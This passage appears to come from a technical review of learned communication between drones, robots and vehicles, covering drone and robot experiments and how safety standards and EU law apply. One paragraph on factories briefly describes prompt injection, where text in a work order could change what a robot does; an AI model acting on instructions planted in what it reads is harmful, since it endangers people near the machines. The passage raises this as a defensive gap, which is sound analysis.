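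The policy also worked in teams larger than the 12 drones it trained with, but with 24 drones the share of episodes with a collision rose by up to 10 percentage points. The share rose by a similar amount under full sharing, so the learned requests were probably not the main cause. The planner treats the minimum distance as a soft constraint, so it can accept a path that breaks the limit, at a penalty, when it finds no better one.

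A much simpler network did about as well. Its choice of whether to ask each drone depended only on that drone's distance, relative position and velocity. This suggests engineers might be able to replace the network with a readable rule, although the two fixed-distance rules the researchers tried were too crude.

### What the real flights tested

Serra-Gómez and colleagues ran the hardware trials with Parrot Bebop 2 quadrotors, small commercial drones. Two drones flew side by side, two swapped places, and then three swapped places, all with the same network and no further training. The drones avoided one another each time. They requested plans mostly when they were close together and rarely when their paths didn't conflict. The researchers repeated the two-drone swap nine times and found the same link between distance and requests.

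These flights show that the planner and the request policy can control real drones, but they are a much weaker test of communication. An external camera system measured every drone's position, and the researchers describe a single computer that ran the policy and the planner and sent commands to the drones, so the drones probably never sent plans to each other by radio. The method also assumes perfect, instantaneous communication, and Serra-Gómez and colleagues leave delays and lost messages for later work.

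Nine flights are also too few to estimate a collision rate. If all nine ended safely, a true rate as high as 28% would be consistent with the result.

### Why this division of labour limits harm

The learned network in the Delft system has very little power, since it can't steer a drone or put anything misleading into a message. An unnecessary request wastes bandwidth. If the network fails to make a necessary request, the planner falls back on an old plan or a constant velocity and still tries to keep the drones apart.

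Because engineers fixed the content of the messages, a receiver can also check them. A plan gives the position the sender should reach in a fifth of a second, and the receiver can observe whether the sender is there. If the sender has strayed more than 10 centimetres from its plan, the receiver stops using the plan. A receiver could not check an unlabelled list of numbers this way. A drone from another manufacturer could join the team, even if it had trained separately, as long as it sent plans in the same format.

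An engineer can also estimate how badly the system would do if the network failed. If the network never requests anything, the system becomes the "no communication" baseline, which the researchers had already measured. This is an advantage over protocols that feed learned messages directly into a learned driving policy, where nobody knows in advance what a wrong message will do.

But the fallback isn't necessarily safe. When 12 drones in a circle all swap places with the drone opposite, they need to share plans to avoid collisions, so a network that never requested plans would cause crashes. The drones also can't stop instantly. The division of labour limits the ways learning can cause harm, but how often harm occurs still depends on the planner and its fallback. A run-time filter of the kind described earlier would have to guard against that harm.

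The method doesn't transfer directly to the crossing with the pedestrian. Each drone can see all the others and only has to find out what they intend, so it can use their positions and speeds to decide when to ask. Car B can't see the pedestrian, and nothing in its view distinguishes a crossing where it needs A's help from one where it doesn't. A sensible rule would be for B to ask at every blind crossing and approach slowly until it gets an answer, but then the network would have nothing to learn.

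### Sharing a network with strangers

A real radio channel also carries other people's traffic. Agarwal and colleagues study agents that get information about a distant vehicle by querying a nearby server (an "edge cloud"). Every 0.1 seconds, each agent decides whether to send a query. It observes only the age of its latest information and the contents of earlier answers, not how many other agents there are or how busy the network is.

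Asking too rarely leaves the agent with old information, and so does asking too often, because queries then wait in a queue. The researchers train their network, QNet, on a very simple model of this. The model has one queue, and the packet at the front finishes with probability q at each step. If an agent queries at random with probability p per step, the average delay works out at

(1 − p)/(q − p) steps.

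With q at 0.5 and steps of 0.1 seconds, this gives:

| Share of steps with a query | Average delay of an answer | Average gap between answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 s | 1.0 s |
| 30% | 0.35 s | 0.33 s |
| 45% | 1.1 s | 0.22 s |

At 10%, answers arrive fresh but go out of date before the next one comes. At 45%, they come often, but each is over a second old. The best rate is in between and depends on q, which the agent can't observe.

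Agarwal and colleagues varied q between 0.05 and 1 in training so that QNet would learn to handle both congested and fast networks. A single model trained on the whole range queried at about the same rate in all network conditions, so they trained three models, for slow, medium and fast networks. At run time, each model estimates the value of querying and of waiting, and the agent takes the action with the highest of the six estimates.

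They then ran QNet, without further training, on ORBIT, a grid of real WiFi radios about 20 metres across. The agents tracked the positions of vehicles from a traffic simulator. The table gives the average error of the agents' estimates, in metres. The last column shows the best of six rules that query when the error exceeds a threshold. A real agent couldn't follow such a rule, because it would have to know the true position already.

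| Agents on the network | Always query | QNet | Best threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 29.2 |

On a quiet network, an agent should query every time. QNet helps when the network is busy, and with 40 agents it cut the error by nearly half. With 25 agents, it matched constant querying, which sent about one and a half times as many queries.

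With 50 agents, every policy failed. An error of 25 metres is about the length of five or six cars, so a vehicle couldn't use the estimate to avoid a collision. Learning couldn't help much because QNet could reduce only the replies to queries. Each agent also sent a 1,024-byte status message ten times a second, and a query was just one bit inside that message. Fifty agents therefore produced about 4.1 million bits per second even if none of them asked for anything, on a link with a nominal rate of 6 million. A learned policy for sharing a channel can't make up for a channel that is too small, so an engineer designing a safety-critical system would have to work out the peak load first.

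The researchers also replayed recordings from mobile networks in New York and Ghent, with two agents at a time. On the slower connections recorded by people on the move, the average error was 1.82 metres with QNet and 2.98 with constant querying. On faster connections, constant querying did slightly better, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

These are among the more realistic tests of communication in this field, because the radios actually interfered with one another and packets were lost. But the agents did not work as a team: they did not exchange messages with one another or move anything in response to an answer. The reported errors are also averages, so a car whose error is usually under two metres may still be badly wrong when another car pulls out.

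### Robots with a code of their own

Seraj and colleagues come closest to testing a fully learned protocol on physical robots. Their system, HetNet, is for teams whose members have different abilities. "Perception" robots can see their surroundings but can't deal with what they find. "Action" robots can put out a fire or capture a target but have no sensors for finding one, so they depend on messages even more than car B does.

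HetNet is a graph network in which each class of robot has its own encoder and decoder. The encoder turns the robot's internal state into a string of bits, and the decoder interprets the strings it receives. The robots weight messages by attention, much as in TarMAC. The team learns from one shared reward, using Gumbel-softmax to pass gradients through the discrete bits. The messages need about 200 times fewer bits than messages in earlier methods that send real numbers.

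In simulation, HetNet needed fewer steps than CommNet, IC3Net, TarMAC and MAGIC to complete two search tasks. In one task, fires spread across a grid, and only HetNet learned to do well in the smallest version. The comparison somewhat favours HetNet, because the other four methods were not designed for teams with different kinds of robot. Seraj and colleagues also report that when they reran an earlier version of HetNet, the results did not fully match those they had published, and they could not determine why.

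The hardware demonstration used the Robotarium, a laboratory with small wheeled robots that researchers can operate remotely. Two perception robots and one action robot performed the fire task. Early in the run, one perception robot detected a fire, the other two robots headed for it, and the action robot put it out. Later, the perception robots split up to search new areas while the action robot went back to a fire they had already found. At the end, all three met at the last fire.

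The action robot's behaviour is reasonable evidence that it was using the messages, since it had no other way of detecting a fire. But the researchers show one run and give no success rate. They don't report what happens on the real robots when the messages are blanked or swapped, so the action robot might have reached some of the fires by following a learned search pattern. The demonstration does show that real robots can follow the paths HetNet produces, which is what the researchers present it as evidence for, but an engineer can learn very little from it about how often the learned code would fail.

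Their simulated noise tests also differ from real radio use. The simulated channel flips individual bits. At the noise level the paper highlights, its formula implies that about 2% of bits are wrong, so roughly 28% of 16-bit messages contain at least one error. The team was still only 4.57% slower than with a perfect channel, which is impressive, but a robot whose radio discards damaged packets would more often receive no message at all.

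### Factories

Factories seem well suited to teams of learning agents. Each machine or vehicle sees only its own surroundings, but what matters is the output of the whole plant, and breakdowns and rush orders keep changing the problem. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026), in *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, propose a design for such plants with three layers:

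- A language model interprets instructions and sets goals, at a slow pace.
- Policies trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning make the frequent decisions, such as which vehicle goes where.
- Conventional controllers, monitors and, where necessary, a certified safety controller have the final say over what the machines do.

This is the Delft division of labour on a larger scale. Suppose two automated vehicles approach the same aisle crossing in a warehouse, and each misreads the other's learned signal as permission to go first. The third layer should still stop them, as long as it has its own sensors and doesn't rely on the same signal.

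Bahrpeyma and Reichelt also recommend that agents use ordinary language only when there is enough time for a language model to run at every round of messages. For decisions that must be made in well under a second, they would use learned numeric messages or none. People would therefore have no readable messages for the fastest decisions, which are often the most dangerous, and this makes the independent third layer more important.

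To judge how close such systems are to use, they define five levels of readiness:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Simulation only |
| 2 | A detailed digital model of a specific plant |
| 3 | A limited trial on physical equipment |
| 4 | Continuous use in production |
| 5 | Certification for a safety-critical role |

They score nine works, most of which add a language model to a team of agents. Eight are at level 1, and the ninth, at level 3, concerns small robots that form patterns on a table, so none is a physical trial in a factory. Only five deal with production scheduling. The others cover supply chains, energy trading and general multi-agent tasks.

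These scores don't directly measure how ready learned protocols are. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt, who say their search was not exhaustive, chose works for their use of language models, and several of these works use the model to design rewards or plan ahead, with no learned messages between agents. Still, the scores suggest that an engineer who wants to use such a system in a factory would find few results from real equipment to rely on.

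None of the reviewed manufacturing works reports a formal safety check of the language model's output before a machine acts on it. None considers prompt injection either, in which text inside a document acts as an instruction to the model. If agents read each other's messages as ordinary language, a sentence in a work order could change what a robot does. A protocol with a short, fixed list of symbols avoids this problem because it can't express such a sentence.

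Bahrpeyma and Reichelt also suggest that future trials report, among other things, the slowest 5% and 1% of response times, the share of missed deadlines, and what the system does when it fails. Averages can hide these. A controller that makes ten decisions a second and is on time for 99% of them misses a deadline every ten seconds on average. That might not matter for a production schedule but could be serious for a vehicle that shares an aisle with people.

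### Evidence of commercial use

Bahrpeyma and Reichelt point to one case, published in 2024, in which conventional multi-agent reinforcement learning reached level 4, continuous use in production. They treat it as proof that such deployment is possible, not as an estimate of how common it is. The case alone isn't evidence that a learned protocol is in use, because agents can learn to act as a team without exchanging messages, or they can exchange data in a format that engineers wrote.

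Published research is a poor guide to what companies use. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt note that their review may be missing unpublished industrial systems. Accidents would also be hard to trace to a learned code. If a vehicle's log contains only a 1 that another vehicle sent shortly before a crash, an investigator would need both vehicles' networks, in the versions running at the time, to tell whether the message was correct, wrong or ignored by the receiver.

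## What safety standards and laws require

A company that puts a learned protocol into a car or a warehouse robot has to comply with laws, and usually with technical standards too. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them. In the European Union, a product that meets a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised for a particular law) is presumed to comply with that law.

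Most of these standards and laws concern how the product behaves and how the manufacturer shows that it is safe. Few deal with the messages machines send each other, so engineers have to infer much of how the rules apply to a learned protocol.

### Road vehicles

Four standards cover different ways in which the cars at the crossing could hurt someone.

| Standard | What it covers | Example at the crossing |
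|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems | A failing chip flips A's bit |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault, including foreseeable misuse | A's camera works but misses a person in dark clothes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Unsafe behaviour that comes from AI components | A's network never learned what to send when someone is lying on the road |
| UL 4600 | The overall argument that an autonomous product is safe | The case that all of these risks together are acceptable |

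ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2011), an early edition of part of ISO 26262, requires engineers to define the system, analyse its hazards and then write a safety concept. They rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and whether people could still avoid the harm. A potentially fatal hazard that nobody can control gets the strictest rating, D, if the situation is very common. Its rating drops by one letter for each step down in how common the situation is, as far as A. A stricter rating requires more rigorous design and testing.

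ISO 21448, from 2022, covers systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough. Engineers following it look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from the ones they find, and test for ones they haven't thought of.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adds guidance for machine learning. Its scope includes AI outside the vehicle that can affect the vehicle's safety, so car B's maker would have to consider the network in car A. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to build "a convincing safety assurance claim", but does not cover specific methods such as deep neural networks in detail.

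UL 4600, which the American safety company UL first published in 2020, centres on a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. For the crossing, the main claim might be that B will not hit a pedestrian hidden by the parked lorry. Supporting claims could be that A detects pedestrians reliably, that B interprets A's bit correctly, and that B approaches slowly when no bit arrives. UL 4600 leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer and requires an independent assessment of the argument. An assessor could reject the whole case if it omitted one claim, such as that A and B still use the same code after an update.

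Two of these standards are changing. The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. ISO scheduled an October 2026 vote on a draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, and UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gave 2027 as the earliest release date for the new edition. In February 2026, ISO also marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

### Machinery and robots

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, and many industry standards derive from it. It has four safety integrity levels. For a safety function in continuous use, level 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level 3 fewer than one per ten million. These rates apply to random hardware failures. For software errors, the standard relies mainly on a disciplined development process.

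ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the workplaces built around them. Manufacturers and integrators must specify the safety functions, such as a protective stop or a speed limit, and how reliable each must be. An engineer could infer that the simplest way to comply is to keep learned messages out of these functions.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, is binding law and applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers follow a directive from 2006. The regulation excludes ordinary motor vehicles but covers most warehouse and factory robots. It treats several machines as one if they work towards the same end and function as an integral whole, and it requires the manufacturer to assess the risks from their interactions. A team of warehouse vehicles with a learned protocol would probably count as one machine.

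According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, third-party assessment is also compulsory for systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. It is unclear whether this includes a network that stops learning before sale. Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the regulation has no explicit technical definition of this behaviour and that the term has caused considerable debate.

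### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has stricter duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Three of them bear directly on learned protocols:

- Robustness: the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems.
- Human oversight: people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it.
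- Documentation: the provider must prepare technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date, and the system must log events automatically.

These duties don't apply directly to most of the products discussed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates and how machinery is treated.

| Product | Do the high-risk duties apply directly? | From when |
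|---|---|---|
| Cars | No, but future vehicle rules on AI must take the requirements into account | No single date |
| Civil drones | No, but future aviation rules on AI must take them into account | No single date |
| Warehouse and factory robots | No, but the Machinery Regulation must include equivalent requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components that manage road traffic | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
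| AI safety components in products such as lifts, if they need third-party assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |

A learned protocol between traffic lights could therefore come under the AI Act before one between cars does. For machines, the practical effect depends on rules that the European Commission still has to write, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Standards are also late. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

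A manufacturer can't necessarily avoid these duties by describing its protocol as a way to save time, because the European Union now defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks, or one whose failure endangers people or property. For example, a warehouse vehicle might save time by speeding up round a blind corner when it receives a learned "clear" message, but a wrong message could kill someone.

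### A specification to test against

Under ISO 26262, engineers derive safety requirements from hazards and verify that the system meets them. A learned protocol has no written definition of its messages to test against, but engineers can still write requirements for the behaviour it produces. One requirement might be that B must stop before the crossing if a person is on it, whatever message B receives. A tester can check this without knowing what a message of 1 means.

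A requirement for A alone is harder to write. "A warns B within 0.2 seconds" can be tested only if the tester knows which symbol is a warning. To find out, engineers could give each symbol to the released version of B, record whether it brakes, and treat the results as the specification. The 2024 draft of ISO's AI standard has clauses on metrics, thresholds and deriving safety requirements, which suggests that measured behaviour could be a large part of the evidence.

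The published scopes of these standards do not require a dictionary of symbols. But without one, engineers can test only whole pairs of cars, and a pass applies only to the pair they tested.

### Tracing each hazard to its evidence

An assessor also needs to follow each hazard through to the evidence that the manufacturer has controlled it. For the crossing, the chain might look like this:

1. Hazard: B drives into a pedestrian whom it can't see.
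2. Safety goal: B never enters an occupied crossing.
3. Requirement: B approaches at no more than 22 km/h unless it has its own clear view.
4. Design: a filter outside the network enforces the limit.
5. Evidence: tests of the filter with correct, wrong and missing messages.

None of the evidence in this chain depends on understanding the network. If the design instead allows A's "clear" to lift the speed limit, the chain must also cover A's camera, A's network, the radio and B's network. In ordinary software, an engineer can often link a requirement to particular lines of code. A learned message depends on thousands or millions of weights, so the engineer would have to link the requirement to training data and test results.

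To support accident investigations and inspections, the European Union requires machinery manufacturers to enable logs of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload. In autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour, software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions, kept for a year. The law doesn't explicitly require these records to include learned messages, but an engineer could reasonably infer that they should, along with the versions of the sender's and receiver's networks.

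### When communication fails

The law is clearest on lost messages. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, hazardous situations must not result from an interruption or fluctuation in a machine's network connection, or from a failure of wireless control. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time. Autonomous mobile machines must perform their safety functions themselves, even when a remote supervisor gives orders.

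A learned protocol in which silence means "clear" would be very hard to reconcile with these rules. A manufacturer could comply by having each vehicle send a message at every step and slow down or stop when an expected message doesn't arrive. Testers could check this by cutting the radio link at the worst possible moment, such as just before two vehicles meet at a blind corner. An average score under random packet loss wouldn't be enough, because the requirement applies to every hazardous situation.

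IEC 61508 is more detailed. Under it, engineers consider messages that the network repeats, deletes, inserts, reorders, corrupts or delays, and messages from a false sender. They can treat the radio as a "black channel", which means they don't rely on it for safety and instead add checks at both ends, such as sequence numbers, time stamps, error-detecting codes and time limits.

Engineers can apply the same checks to a learned message without understanding its content. But these checks establish only that the bit A sent reached B intact and on time. They can't detect whether A now uses the bit to mean something else.

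### When one maker retrains

Suppose two rival companies, Maker 1 and Maker 2, build cars A and B. They train the first versions together, and both cars use 1 for "clear" and 0 for "occupied". A "clear" lets B pass the crossing faster.

A year later, Maker 1 retrains its policy to use a better night camera. It doesn't have Maker 2's network, so it trains its sender with a stand-in receiver. The new pair scores 0.5 in simulation, as before, but 1 now means "occupied". Maker 1 sends the update to its cars overnight. The next morning, A sends 1 because a pedestrian is on the crossing, and B drives on.

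No component failed in the usual sense. A's camera saw the pedestrian, the radio delivered the bit, and B responded as its maker had trained it to. Maker 1's tests all passed because both halves of the test pair had changed together.

ISO 26262 requires engineers to analyse the impact of a change before they release it. UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates also requires a carmaker to have a process for identifying which other systems depend on the updated one. Maker 2 could argue that these systems include its cars, but a maker could also read the rule as covering only systems inside the same vehicle.

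For machinery, whether retraining requires new approval depends on how the manufacturer obtained the original approval. If an outside body examined and approved the type, the European Union's machinery law requires the manufacturer to report any change that may affect compliance and to obtain an additional approval. But the same law's term "substantial modification" covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so planned retraining would fall outside it, even if the retraining changed the meaning of every symbol the agents use.

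Maker 1 could have caught the problem by testing the old and new versions of A on the same two scenes, one clear and one occupied, and comparing the bits. Testing is harder with 128 symbols, some of them rare. If one symbol comes up once in 10,000 approaches, testers need about 30,000 random approaches for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A stored set of scenes that triggers each symbol would be much more efficient, though it could still miss a symbol whose meaning depends on the situation.

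Maker 1 could also prevent the change by training the new A against a frozen copy of the released B. For this, Maker 2 would have to share B's network, or at least let Maker 1 send B test messages.

### Compatibility between manufacturers

ISO 26262 has rules for dividing safety work between a customer and its suppliers, but rival carmakers usually have no customer-supplier contract with each other. Maker 2 can follow ISO/PAS 8800 and treat A's network as a possible source of harm, but this gives it no right to inspect that network or delay Maker 1's update.

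Testing every combination quickly becomes a lot of work. If five makers each have four versions on the road, each of the 20 versions can send to 16 versions from other makers, which makes 320 sender-receiver combinations. Each new release adds 32 more, because it has to work with the other makers' 16 versions as both sender and receiver. With a published message format, each version would need testing mainly against that one document.

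A version number in every message would be a simple safeguard. If B doesn't recognise A's version, it ignores the message and approaches slowly. This would have prevented the accident in the example, as long as Maker 1 changed the number when it retrained. However, the cars gain nothing from communicating until somebody has tested the new combination.

Makers that want to keep a learned code could also freeze it and publish a table of its symbols, when to send each one and how receivers must respond. Each maker could then retrain everything else, but the learned protocol would effectively have become an engineered one.

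### Does certification require interpretability?

The European Union requires an autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, including "what it is going to do and why". The AI Act requires that people can interpret a high-risk system's output. Both rules concern what the machine communicates to people. A warehouse vehicle might show an operator "stopping: vehicle ahead" while it exchanges unreadable symbols with other vehicles. An engineer might infer that the explanation has to match the real cause of the stop, which is harder to verify if that cause was an unreadable message.

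One argument for a broader requirement is that the Machinery Regulation lets authorities demand the source code or programming logic of safety-related software when they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as "unambiguous and understandable to humans". A file with millions of trained weights isn't understandable in that sense, but a manufacturer could argue that it has complied by providing the program that runs the network and a written account of the rules around it, since both are understandable.

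The stronger argument is practical. Testers can't try every situation, and knowing what a message means helps them find the situations that matter. It also helps engineers work out what retraining changed, and helps investigators determine why two cars crashed.

Critics of such a requirement can reply that explanations are often wrong. A message may correlate with braking without causing it, and a dictionary from one training run can fail on the next. An assessor who trusts a false explanation may be worse off than one who has only test results. A pedestrian's safety depends on B's behaviour, which testers can measure directly.

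The rarer failures must be, the longer testing takes. Showing with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once per million hours, the limit for level 2 of IEC 61508, takes about three million hours of testing with no failures. A fleet of 1,000 warehouse vehicles running day and night would need about four months to reach that total, and almost three and a half years to reach the total for level 3. These calculations use the hardware limits as a rough guide and assume that test conditions match real use. Retraining could also make much of the evidence obsolete, in which case a manufacturer that updates its network every few months would never finish testing.

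An independent safety system makes the task much easier. If a separate laser scanner and brake fail to stop the vehicle once in 1,000 dangerous approaches, the learned policy needs to cause fewer than one dangerous approach per 1,000 hours to keep the combined failure rate below one per million hours. Three thousand hours without a dangerous approach would be enough to show that, and the whole fleet would accumulate those hours in three hours of operation. The calculation works only if the policy and the safety system fail independently and the scanner can detect the hazard in time.

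Where messages can only make a machine more cautious, or where an independent system can prevent the harm, extensive testing could reasonably replace interpretability. It is a much weaker substitute where a learned "clear" message can remove the last protection. The manufacturer would then need to know what the message means and how the receiver uses it, or else run so many tests that few manufacturers could afford to repeat them after each update.
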